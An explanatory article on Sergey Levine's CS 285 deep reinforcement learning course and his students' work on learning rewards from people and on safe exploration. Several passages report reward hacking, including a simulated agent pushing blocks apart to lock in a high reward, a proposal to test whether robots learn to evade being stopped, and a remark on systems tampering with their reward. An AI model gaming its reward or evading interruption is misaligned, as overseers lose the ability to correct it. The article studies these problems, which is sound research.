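# Sergey Levine's teaching and influence: CS 285 and the students of the RAIL lab

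## What CS 285 teaches, who studied with Levine, and how the course spread

Sergey Levine is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how machines, especially robots, can learn to make decisions. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 2014 and joined the Berkeley faculty in fall 2016, according to *Sergey Levine*, a biography for L4DC, a conference on learning and control. At Berkeley he leads the Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) and teaches CS 285, a graduate course on deep reinforcement learning whose lectures are free to watch online.

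Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, and deep RL does this with neural networks. Levine's students have worked on two difficulties with this approach. Somebody has to specify the reward, and the agent makes mistakes while it learns.

### The ideas, in roughly the order Levine teaches them

At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything relevant about its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. A reward function $r(s_t,a_t)$ scores what the agent does and so defines its task. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The world then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$. These probabilities are called the dynamics.

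According to JackYFL (2026), in *CS285 DRL Notes-Lecture 1 Introduction*, Levine's first lecture contrasts reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised learning, the ordinary kind of machine learning. A supervised learner gets independent examples with the right answers attached. An RL agent picks its own actions, which affect what it encounters later, and it gets a reward instead of the right answers.

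What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for picking up a parcel, 0 for crossing the room and 10 for handing the parcel over. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 9.1$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the return is only 3.5, because the delivery reward comes two steps after the pickup and is multiplied by 0.25. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on.

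The course begins with imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated behaviour and needs no reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a network to predict an expert's action from the state the expert was in. Small errors compound, because an error can carry the agent into a state the expert never visited, for which the network has no training examples. A policy might err 1% of the time in states like those in the demonstrations, on a task of 100 steps. If errors did no lasting harm, it would average about one bad step per run. In the worst case, every step from the first error onward is bad, and the average is about 37. For small error rates, this worst-case average grows with the square of the task's length. In DAgger, a standard remedy, the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for the states the learner reached, and the policy is retrained on the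 enlarged data.

**Policy gradients.** To improve on the expert, the agent needs a reward. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, see how things turned out and adjust $\theta$ in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more likely, and $\Psi_t$ weights it by how well things went. In the simplest version, $\Psi_t$ is the return. This works badly if, for example, every run of a game earns between 90 and 110 points, because the update then tries to make every action taken more likely. Subtracting the average of 100 gives better runs a positive weight and worse runs a negative one. Actor-critic methods also train another network, the critic, to estimate the expected return. All these methods need a lot of data, because the formula averages over the current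 policy's behaviour, so each change of policy requires new trials or a correction for the old ones.

**Q-learning.** Here the agent learns the Q-function and acts by picking the action with the highest value. *Deep RL Notes*, a student-written textbook on Levine's lectures, gives the loop. Store past experience in a buffer, draw a batch from it, compute for each transition the target

$$y = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

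and move $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, the target is 10; an estimate of 8 should go up. Old experience remains usable, which saves trials. The weak spot is the maximum. Among many noisy estimates, the largest is often one that is too high, and the update then copies the mistake backwards into earlier states.

**Model-based and offline RL.** An agent can also learn a model of the dynamics and use it to plan. This reduces the number of real trials too, but a planner that searches hard will find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Offline RL learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, without new trials, which is attractive wherever a trial could hurt someone. However, it worsens the overestimation that comes from maximizing over Q-values. If the Q-function overrates an action that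 isn't in the recorded data, the agent can't try the action and correct the estimate. Conservative Q-learning, developed by Levine's student Aviral Kumar and colleagues, addresses this by keeping the estimated values of such actions low.

**Control as probabilistic inference.** Levine also teaches a different view of the whole subject, which he described in a 2018 tutorial. One assumes that the agent acted well and infers what it probably did, rather than looking for the policy that earns the most reward. Each step has a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, "the agent acted optimally here", which is yes with probability $\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$. Rewards must be at or below zero so that this is a valid probability. Given that every $\mathcal{O}_t$ is yes, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, a whole run of states and actions, is proportional to $p(\tau)\exp(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t))$. In this maximum-entropy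 model, the probability of a behaviour rises exponentially with its reward, so near-optimal behaviour also occurs. If the dynamics make two runs equally likely and their total rewards are −1 and −2, the first is about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

Student notes headed CS 185, *lecture 13*, use a lottery to explain a problem with this. If you condition on having won, buying the ticket looks like a good decision, because the reasoning treats luck as part of the plan. The solution is to hold the dynamics fixed and infer only the actions. This gives an ordinary RL objective with a bonus for entropy, which means keeping the policy's choices varied.

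**Inverse RL.** The topics since imitation learning have all assumed that the reward function is given. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers it from demonstrated behaviour. Standard imitation copies an expert's actions without reasoning about outcomes, whereas people copy the expert's intent and "might take very different actions", according to the notes on lecture 20 in *CS 285* (2024). For example, a child who watches an adult reach for a high shelf fetches a chair to reach it too.

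The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The maximum-entropy model narrows the choice, because it turns a reward function into a prediction about behaviour that can be more or less accurate. Given $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$, one picks the parameters $\psi$ of the reward to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_\psi(\tau_i) - \log Z,$$

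where $r_\psi(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory and $Z$ adds up $p(\tau)\exp(r_\psi(\tau))$ over every trajectory the agent could have produced. The left-hand term raises the reward of what the expert did. The $\log Z$ term lowers the reward of everything else, and without it a network could simply score all behaviour sky-high. The all-zero reward now does poorly, since it predicts aimless wandering and the expert did not wander. Some ambiguity survives: on tasks of fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing.

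Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a lot of computation because each adjustment of the reward requires solving a complete RL problem to find near-optimal behaviour under it, according to *Lecture 14* of the CS 185 notes. Chelsea Finn and Justin Fu, both students of Levine's, developed methods to avoid this, including Fu's adversarial IRL.

### From CS 294-112 to CS 285

John Schulman, then a graduate student of the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel and later a co-founder of OpenAI, taught the course before Levine did, in fall 2015, as CS 294-112. A student who took it wrote in *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning (CS 294-112) at Berkeley* (2015) that about eighty people came, more than the room could safely hold, so Schulman gave each lecture twice a day. There were no videos of the lectures, which the student described as long derivations with little intuition. The second homework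 came out more than a month after the first was due, and the staff cancelled the rest.

The spring 2017 edition ran for a full semester instead of eight weeks, with four assignments, and the staff put slides, homework and recordings online. The same student followed it without enrolling, and wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning (CS 294-112) at Berkeley, Take Two* (2017) that the assignments had been the most useful part. The videos were less useful because the student relied on captions, and had to skip the videos that lacked them and read the slides instead.

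Levine, Finn and Schulman shared the teaching that spring. The Chinese portal NetEase reposted the recordings in 2023, including Finn's *Advanced topics in imitation and safety*, and their titles show who gave each lecture. Of the 19 lectures, Schulman gave eight, including those on policy gradients, Q-learning and exploration. Levine gave four, on supervised learning, planning, learned models and imitating optimal controllers. Finn, still a doctoral student, gave three, including the one on inverse RL. She therefore deserves a good part of the early credit that people give "Levine's course" for teaching a generation to learn rewards from demonstrations.

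Safety appears in two of the 19 titles, each time alongside another topic. Finn lectured on imitation and safety, and Aviv Tamar gave a guest lecture on generalization and safety in reinforcement learning and control. It is unclear from the titles what either lecturer meant by safety, which in control engineering can mean something as narrow as keeping a machine within its physical limits.

The course later became CS 285, titled "Deep Reinforcement Learning, Decision Making, and Control". csdiy.wiki's *CS285*, part of a self-study guide to computer science courses, lists CS 188 and CS 189, Berkeley's introductions to artificial intelligence and machine learning, as prerequisites. It puts the work at about 80 hours, with five programming assignments in which students complete partly written code, compare classical methods and write up the results. By fall 2022 Levine was recording the lectures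 in advance and using class time for questions. This suits outsiders well because the recordings contain all his lecture material.

Outsiders have accepted his offer. NetEase's counter showed about 73,000 viewers for the 2017 series, though that figure covers only one repost in one country and doesn't show how many viewers did the assignments. In *CS285*, a set of notes, the Berkeley student Zhao recommends the recordings to anyone learning alone, partly for the questions students ask in them. JackYFL began posting notes on the lectures in March 2026. These examples don't give a worldwide total, but they show people working through the material on their own more than ten years after Schulman's first edition.

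Levine has kept changing the content. The 2023 edition has a lecture on RL with sequence models and language models, subjects absent from the 2017 lecture titles. There is probably a newer edition. ScholarLink's *Dr. Sergey Levine*, a third-party directory of limited authority, lists both CS 185 and CS 285 among his courses, each called "Deep Reinforcement Learning". The CS 185 notes are undated and don't mention Berkeley or Levine, but like CS 285 they go through control as inference to inverse RL. They also cover group relative policy optimization, a way of training language models that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, so they must come from a class later than the 2023 lectures.

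Those notes describe chatbots much as they describe robots, with the language model as the policy and the text so far as the state. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The lecturer presents this in the same session as inverse RL, as another way to learn a reward function from human behaviour.

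### Six former students

| Former student | Doctoral study | Advisers | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Finn | Berkeley | Levine, Pieter Abbeel | Professor, Stanford |
| Benjamin Eysenbach | Carnegie Mellon | Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Levine | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Abhishek Gupta | Berkeley | Levine, Pieter Abbeel | Teaches at the University of Washington |
| Aviral Kumar | Berkeley | Levine | Not confirmed |
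| Justin Fu | Berkeley | Levine | Not confirmed |
| Siddharth Reddy | Berkeley | Anca Dragan, Levine | Not confirmed |

"Levine's students" is shorthand, because four of the six had a second adviser and Eysenbach did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon rather than Berkeley. He worked there under Salakhutdinov and Levine, and spent several years in Google's research groups before and during the doctorate, according to UCSP's *Benjamin Eysenbach*, a speaker's biography from a Peruvian university. Finn has worked at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that Levine co-founded, though sources conflict on whether Finn is still there.

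Finn, Fu and Reddy worked on finding out what people want. Reddy used a method called ReQueST, in which people answer questions about imagined situations. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta worked on learning without doing damage.

### Where the course went

An explicit credit is much better evidence that one teacher influenced another than a shared syllabus is. A shared syllabus is weak evidence because any two courses on deep RL will overlap on the field's standard topics, such as policy gradients, Q-learning and imitation learning.

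The clearest example is Daniel Brown's slide deck at Utah, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*. It opens with a note that some slides are "adapted from Sergey Levine (CS 285)" and from another teacher, Alina Vereshchaka, but Brown does not mark which. The deck covers much of the same material as Levine's lecture on inverse RL: why one should infer a reward instead of copying actions, why the problem has infinitely many solutions, the maximum-entropy model, and Finn's guided cost learning.

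Brown then presents his own research, in which people rank demonstrations from worse to better and a network learns a reward that agrees with the ranking. Because the ranking indicates what counts as improvement, the agent can outperform the best demonstration. In an Atari driving game, an agent trained on 12 ranked demonstrations scored 520, while the best demonstration scored 84. Near the end, Brown discusses reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what its designer wanted. He attributes it to learned rewards that rely on accidental patterns in the data and to methods that choose a single reward without considering alternatives. The lecture thus combines material from CS 285 with a discussion of a central problem in AI safety, though the deck gives no reason to think that the discussion of reward hacking came from Levine.

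Other teachers refer their students to Levine's course without saying that they borrow from it. Chen-Yu Wei's spring 2026 course at the University of Virginia, which starts with simple one-step choice problems and works up to full RL, lists Levine's "Deep Reinforcement Learning" first of four resources, ahead of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Georgia Tech's *CS 8803 — Special Topics Seminar* (2025) is a graduate course on deep RL. Its website, PAIR's *CS 8803 DRL*, lists Levine's course seventh among resources that also include courses from Stanford and Alberta. It seems likely that the fall 2024 schedule there also borrows from Levine, although it includes no credit to him. It lists policy gradients, actor-critic methods, value function methods, deep RL with Q-functions, advanced policy gradients, and optimal control and planning in Levine's order and very nearly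 his wording, followed later by two sessions on exploration and two on inverse RL.

Berkeley's influence also spread outside CS 285. In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Duan (2026) thanks Berkeley's Deep RL Bootcamp, along with courses at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Pennsylvania. Finn taught inverse RL at the bootcamp and, in her slides (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), made the same case against merely copying an expert's actions. Teachers could therefore learn the idea from Levine's circle without using CS 285.

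The courses that former students now run resemble CS 285, Finn's most closely. Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers imitation, policy gradients, actor-critic methods, Q-learning and offline RL, in that order, followed by a lecture on reward learning. The next two sessions apply RL to language models, starting with training on people's preferences, and students may build a small language-model RL system as their final project. The course page does not credit Levine. The likeness is probably not simple inheritance, since Finn was teaching inverse RL at Berkeley in 2017 and helped shape the course that CS 224R resembles.

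Gupta's course at the University of Washington, *CSE 579*, covers a similar range of topics, including imitation learning, inverse RL, and offline and multi-task learning. Students derive the algorithms from first principles and do an open-ended research project.

Eysenbach has moved further from the pattern. The description of his introductory course at Princeton, *COS 435 / ECE 433*, names exploration and generalization as key challenges and does not mention reward learning. His fall 2025 seminar, *Inference in Action* (2025), studies RL through probabilistic inference, the view that Levine set out in his 2018 tutorial. The resemblance is strong, though Eysenbach credits nobody for it on the seminar's page. He could also draw on Carnegie Mellon's deep RL course, where his *teaching* record shows he was head teaching assistant in 2019 and 2020.

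## Learning what people want: the work of Finn, Fu and Reddy

In 2017 Levine and Anca Dragan, a Berkeley colleague who studies how robots interact with people, proposed a research project on AI safety. An AI agent optimises a hand-written objective, and a careless one can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, Levine and Dragan thought it plausible that the number of ways to abuse a simple reward grows exponentially with the complexity of the agent's surroundings. If so, a simple simulation would hide most of the problem, so they wanted to study it on real robots that keep learning.

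One of Levine's robots, which learned to grasp objects by practising, had already come to prefer rubber erasers overwhelmingly because it had soon found a good way to pick them up. The preference came from the robot's data rather than its objective. The robot chose what to practise on, so its early success skewed the data it collected later.

Levine and Dragan also planned experiments to elicit unwanted behavior from robots. They might ask a robot to deliver a container of liquid when emptying the container first would make the job easier. They would physically stop a robot mid-task to see whether it learned to evade them. The remedies they wanted to test included inverse reinforcement learning and estimates of the robot's own uncertainty.

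The funder Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts totalling $1,450,016 in October 2017, according to its grant page, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. The project was to take a fifth of each professor's time for four years, with help from four graduate students. It is hard to trace what the money produced, because the page reports no results. Finn's main paper on reward learning came out before the grant. Fu's came out in the same month and credits the National Science Foundation, and Reddy's followed in 2019 and credits an NVIDIA fellowship. The proposal therefore shows what Levine regarded as a safety problem, but not that the grant paid for his students' best-known work on it.

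### Finn: training the reward and the policy together

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. The hard part is computing the term $Z$, which sums over everything the agent could have done. Ziebart's group could compute it exactly in small worlds with a limited set of states, but not for a robot arm, which can move in endlessly many ways.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated $Z$ from samples instead. They worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped. Written with rewards, their estimate from $M$ sampled trajectories is

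$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(r_\psi(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the sampling policy produces the trajectory $\tau$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the sampler's habits: if it produces one movement ten times as often as another, each occurrence counts a tenth as much. The estimate is still poor if the samples miss the high-reward movements, since those make up most of $Z$, and an arm that moves at random will almost never put a plate in a rack.

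Finn's solution was to train the sampling policy alongside the reward. The robot tries the task a few times with its current policy. The program then adjusts the reward network so that the demonstrations score well relative to all the attempts so far, improves the policy slightly under the new reward, and repeats the cycle. This takes one gradual RL run instead of the many complete ones that earlier methods needed. A limit on how fast the policy may change keeps it from adapting too much to a bad early reward.

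A neural network can represent far more rewards than a few hand-picked features can, so even more rewards can fit the same demonstrations. Finn and colleagues narrowed the choice with two extra penalties. One favours rewards that change smoothly over time, and the other favours rewards that keep rising as a demonstration approaches its goal. These penalties reflect the designers' assumptions about what a task looks like, so the method still relies on some human judgement. When they tried to learn a reward directly from camera pixels, too many rewards fitted the demonstrations and the attempt failed.

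The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in which a person moved the arm by hand. The first task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. A reward they wrote themselves had made the robot so aggressive that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, while the best earlier method never did. The second task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to find by camera. Guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the earlier method.

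In the pouring task, success fell to 34% when the researchers kept only the learned reward and used it to train a new policy for new cup positions. The 84.7% came from policies trained together with the reward on the new position. The robot had learned to pour, but its reward described pouring accurately only near the situations it had sampled. That is a serious shortcoming if the aim is to find out what somebody wants, and not just to get almonds into a cup.

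### Fu: rewards that survive a change in the world

Justin Fu worked on this transfer problem. His method builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Finn, Paul Christiano, Abbeel and Levine had shown in 2016 that guided cost learning fits this scheme, with the policy as the imitator and the reward inside the discriminator. But their version scored whole trajectories, and it learned badly when Fu's team tried it.

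Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged single steps instead. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert is

$$D = \frac{\exp(f)}{\exp(f)+\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a learned score and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes the action. Training repeats four steps:

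1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train $D$ to tell the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Give each step the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which works out to $f - \log \pi(a\mid s)$.
4. Improve the policy on this reward.

If $\exp(f)$ is 0.6 for an action that the policy takes with probability 0.2, then $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is $\log 3$, about 1.1. This reward pushes the policy to take the action more often. When the policy's probability reaches 0.6, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is zero. At the end of successful training, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, and $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action.

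That is enough to imitate the expert, but $f$ describes the expert's goal poorly because it mixes the goal with which actions work in the training world. The underlying difficulty is reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, doesn't change the optimal policy. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher $\Phi$, but loses that gain when it leaves. Demonstrations therefore can't show whether a reward contains shaping.

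A small example shows how shaping does harm later. A corridor has positions 0, 1 and 2, and the agent can press left or right. It earns 1 for each step it begins at position 2 and nothing elsewhere, and pressing towards a wall leaves it where it is. Let $\Phi$ equal the position and let $\gamma$ be 1, so that the shaped reward is the true reward plus the change in position:

| Position | Press left | Press right |
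|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Pressing right is best everywhere, so the agent walks to position 2 and stays there, as it would under the true reward. Now suppose someone reverses the controls. If the agent learned its reward on states and actions, it still has this table. At position 0, pressing right now bumps it against the wall and gives a reward of 1 every time, the highest in the table. To stay at position 2, it would have to press left, which gives 0. The learned reward therefore leads the agent to stay at position 0, where the true reward is 0.

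AIRL avoids this by giving the score a fixed structure:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The $h$ terms can absorb the shaping, and after training one discards them and keeps $g$. In the corridor, $g$ would be 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, plus some constant, and it would lead the agent to position 2 under either set of controls. Fu and colleagues proved that the ideal $g$ is the true reward plus a constant if the world has no randomness and the true reward depends only on the state.

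They also proved two more general theorems about rewards they call disentangled. A learned reward is disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward even when the dynamics change. The first theorem covers the case where the true reward depends only on the state. In that case, a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it also depends only on the state and explains optimal behaviour in the training world. By the second theorem, a reward can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

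The first theorem requires the training world to be decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, and chains of such links must connect all states. The corridor meets this condition. A chessboard on which a piece must move one square up, down or sideways every turn does not, because every move changes the color of the piece's square, so no chain links black squares to white ones. A learned reward could include an unnoticed bonus for black squares there, since the piece lands on black every other turn whatever the agent does. If the rules later let the piece stand still, the agent would keep it on a black square to collect the bonus.

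The assumption that the true reward depends only on states is also restrictive. People care about how an agent acts as well as where it ends up, and even a simple penalty for motor effort depends on actions. On one simulated running task where the environment did not change, limiting AIRL to rewards based on states cut its score from 1,840 to 892, while the expert scored 1,811.

In the transfer tests, the researchers learned a reward in one simulated world, then used it to train a new policy in another. In the first test, the expert had passed a wall on the left, but the wall then moved, so the new policy had to go around it on the right. In the second, the researchers shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant". The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better. The maze scores are from Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)*, a benchmark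 listing that reproduces the paper's results.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Copying the trained policy (GAIL) | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Guided cost learning as an adversarial network, better variant | −40.2 | −43.4 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

GAIL uses an adversarial method to imitate an expert without recovering a reward. In the maze, AIRL did almost as well as training on the true reward. The version that learned its reward on states and actions scored −31.2 because it still favoured the old, blocked route. The ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, which no other learned method managed, but it scored only about 40% of what was possible with the true reward. The evidence for transfer is therefore strong in the maze and partial for the ant.

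### Later work on AIRL

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced much of this to the choice of RL algorithm. Some of those studies had used soft actor-critic, which Levine helped to develop and which rewards an agent for varying its actions. That bonus helps imitation, but the team proved that during reward learning it leaves information about the old policy, and so about the old dynamics, in the learned reward. They recommend learning the reward with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and then using soft actor-critic to train the agent in the new environment. In tests on three pairs of mazes and two altered versions of a simulated ant, agents trained this way scored nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

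The same paper gives a counterexample to Fu's first theorem. It has three states. The agent moves at random from the middle state to any of the three, and it never leaves either end state. This world is decomposable, yet AIRL can't determine its reward, because when transitions are random one can check only averages over the possible next states. The paper proposes another condition, $\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1$, where $P$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|S|$ is the number of states. This means there must not be two or more separate regions in which the expert can get stuck.

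Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large worlds almost always meet this condition. They treat the unknown dynamics as a random matrix, but real dynamics are structured. A robot, for example, moves only to nearby positions. The condition also can't be sufficient. The chessboard meets it as long as the expert sometimes makes every legal move, because the piece can then get from any square to any other, yet AIRL still fails to recover the bonus for black squares. The experiments are therefore a better reason to trust AIRL's rewards than either condition.

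A related problem arises when the expert's world differs from the learner's from the start, as when one car learns from demonstrations on another. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bounded the resulting loss for maximum-entropy IRL by

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of the reward and $d$ measures how far the two sets of dynamics differ. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that no policy can earn more than 10. If one car slips into the wrong state 5% of the time where the other never does, $d$ is 0.1 and the possible loss is 9. That is a worst case, but the bound is tight, so small differences can matter a great deal.

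Researchers still use AIRL. *ARM-IRL* (2025), for example, applies it to measuring the resilience of systems, but does not test again whether the rewards transfer.

A more basic objection to both Finn's and Fu's methods is that they assume the demonstrator is close to optimal and rarely makes serious mistakes. That fits occasional slips, but people also repeat the same mistake. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut drives the long way home every day, and maximum-entropy IRL would account for this by assigning a reward to the long road. Fu's experiments don't test this problem, because the experts were RL agents trained on the true reward. Even a perfect expert can be a poor source of demonstrations if its behavior never varies. The manual for an open-source version, imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, requires an expert whose choices include some randomness.

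### Reddy: asking about imagined behaviour

Another problem with demonstrations is that a careful driver doesn't show what a crash looks like, so a reward learned from careful driving may be badly wrong about crashes. Siddharth Reddy worked on this with Dragan, Levine, and DeepMind's Shane Legg and Jan Leike. In their method, ReQueST, people judge behaviour that the agent has simulated but not carried out, so nobody has to be good at the task or crash the car.

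*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that first trains a world model on recorded experience. This model is a network that predicts what each action will lead to. The program uses it to generate short imagined episodes, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several networks learn to predict the labels, and each label carries a fixed reward. In the navigation task, the rewards were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so a step predicted to be 40% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe gets −0.6. Finally, an agent plans with the world model and the learned reward.

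The program searches for four kinds of episode:

- Episodes on which the networks disagree most, since the answers will teach them most.
- Episodes with the highest predicted reward. If the user finds one of these bad, the label exposes reward hacking before any agent has acted on it.
- Episodes with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of unsafe behaviour.
- Episodes unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

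In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right, close to the trap, during testing. Early on, the reward networks had been trained on examples in which the reward rose on the way to the goal, and they wrongly predicted that it would keep rising past the goal. The high-reward episodes revealed this error, and "neutral" labels corrected it. ReQueST eventually recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods, which could get labels only for behaviour in the training world, recognised none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

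The test conditions favoured ReQueST. The researchers put the trap where the comparison methods would rarely go during training, programmed the world model by hand, and used a program that knew the true reward as the user. When training and test started from the same place, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. The result shows that asking about imagined behaviour helps when the agent will face new situations, provided that the world model is accurate and the answers are right. ReQueST also did better than the other methods in a car-racing game with a learned world model, but the user was again a program.

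Collecting data to train the world model may itself be dangerous. Learning what happens at the edge of a cliff, for example, may require going near it. In the racing game, the data came from random driving, which is unsafe. Reddy and colleagues reply that one world model can serve many tasks, which spreads the risk of collecting data across them, and that one could train it on safe demonstrations instead.

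DeepMind tried the second option with real people. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a simulated 3D arena in which an agent had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told to stay safe, spent 160 hours exploring it to provide data for the world model. They spent another 10 hours judging imagined episodes, drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing over time instead of choosing labels. With the three original labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple.

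The agent trained on the curves ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training than a standard RL agent. All of those events were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The standard agent ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to.

In another arena, the distance between two movable blocks set the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed them apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agents did the task. The standard agent's behavior is the kind of reward hacking that Levine and Dragan had wanted to study, although it happened in simulation rather than on a real robot.

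Even here, ReQueST learned only part of the reward from people. The curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand beside one. To prevent this, the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating it. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some dangers give no warning. A robot carrying a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until the moment it lets go, so there are few nearly unsafe states for people to mark down. And if a future system tampers with its reward in a way that people can't recognise, their judgements won't reveal it.

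### Helping without inferring a reward

Levine and Dragan have also worked on helping people without guessing what they want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis, Levine, Benjamin Eysenbach and Dragan train a helper to increase a person's influence over what happens next, a quantity known as empowerment. A helper in a kitchen might clear the way to the stove without knowing which dish the cook has in mind. The method did better than earlier empowerment methods on simple benchmarks, and it also worked in a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

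This answers the objection that many rewards fit the same behaviour, because the helper doesn't have to choose among them. More influence is usually useful, but sometimes people want a particular result and would rather not have the options. A helper that empowers one person may also do so at another's expense, and to tell when that is happening, it would need to know something about what each of them wants.

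## Avoiding damage during trial and error: the work of Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta

Even an agent with exactly the right reward has to make mistakes to learn. Mistakes in a simulator are harmless, but a real robot can break itself or something else, or get stuck where it can't recover. Engineers often write rules about what to avoid, but the rules soon need exceptions. For example, a rule against a robot hitting itself needs an exception for clapping. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while avoiding damaging or irreversible mistakes.

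### Eysenbach: learning to undo

Benjamin Eysenbach worked on this problem as a resident at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) treats behaviour as safe if the agent can undo it. The agent learns a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that returns everything to its starting state, which a person would otherwise have to do after each attempt.

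The reset policy has its own Q-function and its own reward, which is high in states that resemble the starting ones. If that reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, then, leaving discounting aside, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is the probability of getting back after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. With a threshold of 0.4, a robot turns back if its next step would leave it with an estimated 30% chance of returning. It may take the same step once the reset policy has improved and the estimate has risen to 50%. A person intervenes only if the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

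The Q-function is unreliable in states the agent has never visited, so the researchers trained 20 networks and usually stopped the forward policy if any one of them gave a value below the threshold. With a single network, the agent failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

All the tests were in simulation and compared the new agent with an ordinary one that got a manual reset after every attempt. When pushing a puck to a goal, the new agent learned somewhat more slowly but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. When running a two-legged "cheetah" along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as the ordinary agent and ended with a much higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. But too much caution can stop the learning altogether. In a small grid world, agents that turned back whenever any network gave a low value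 never solved the task at the higher thresholds.

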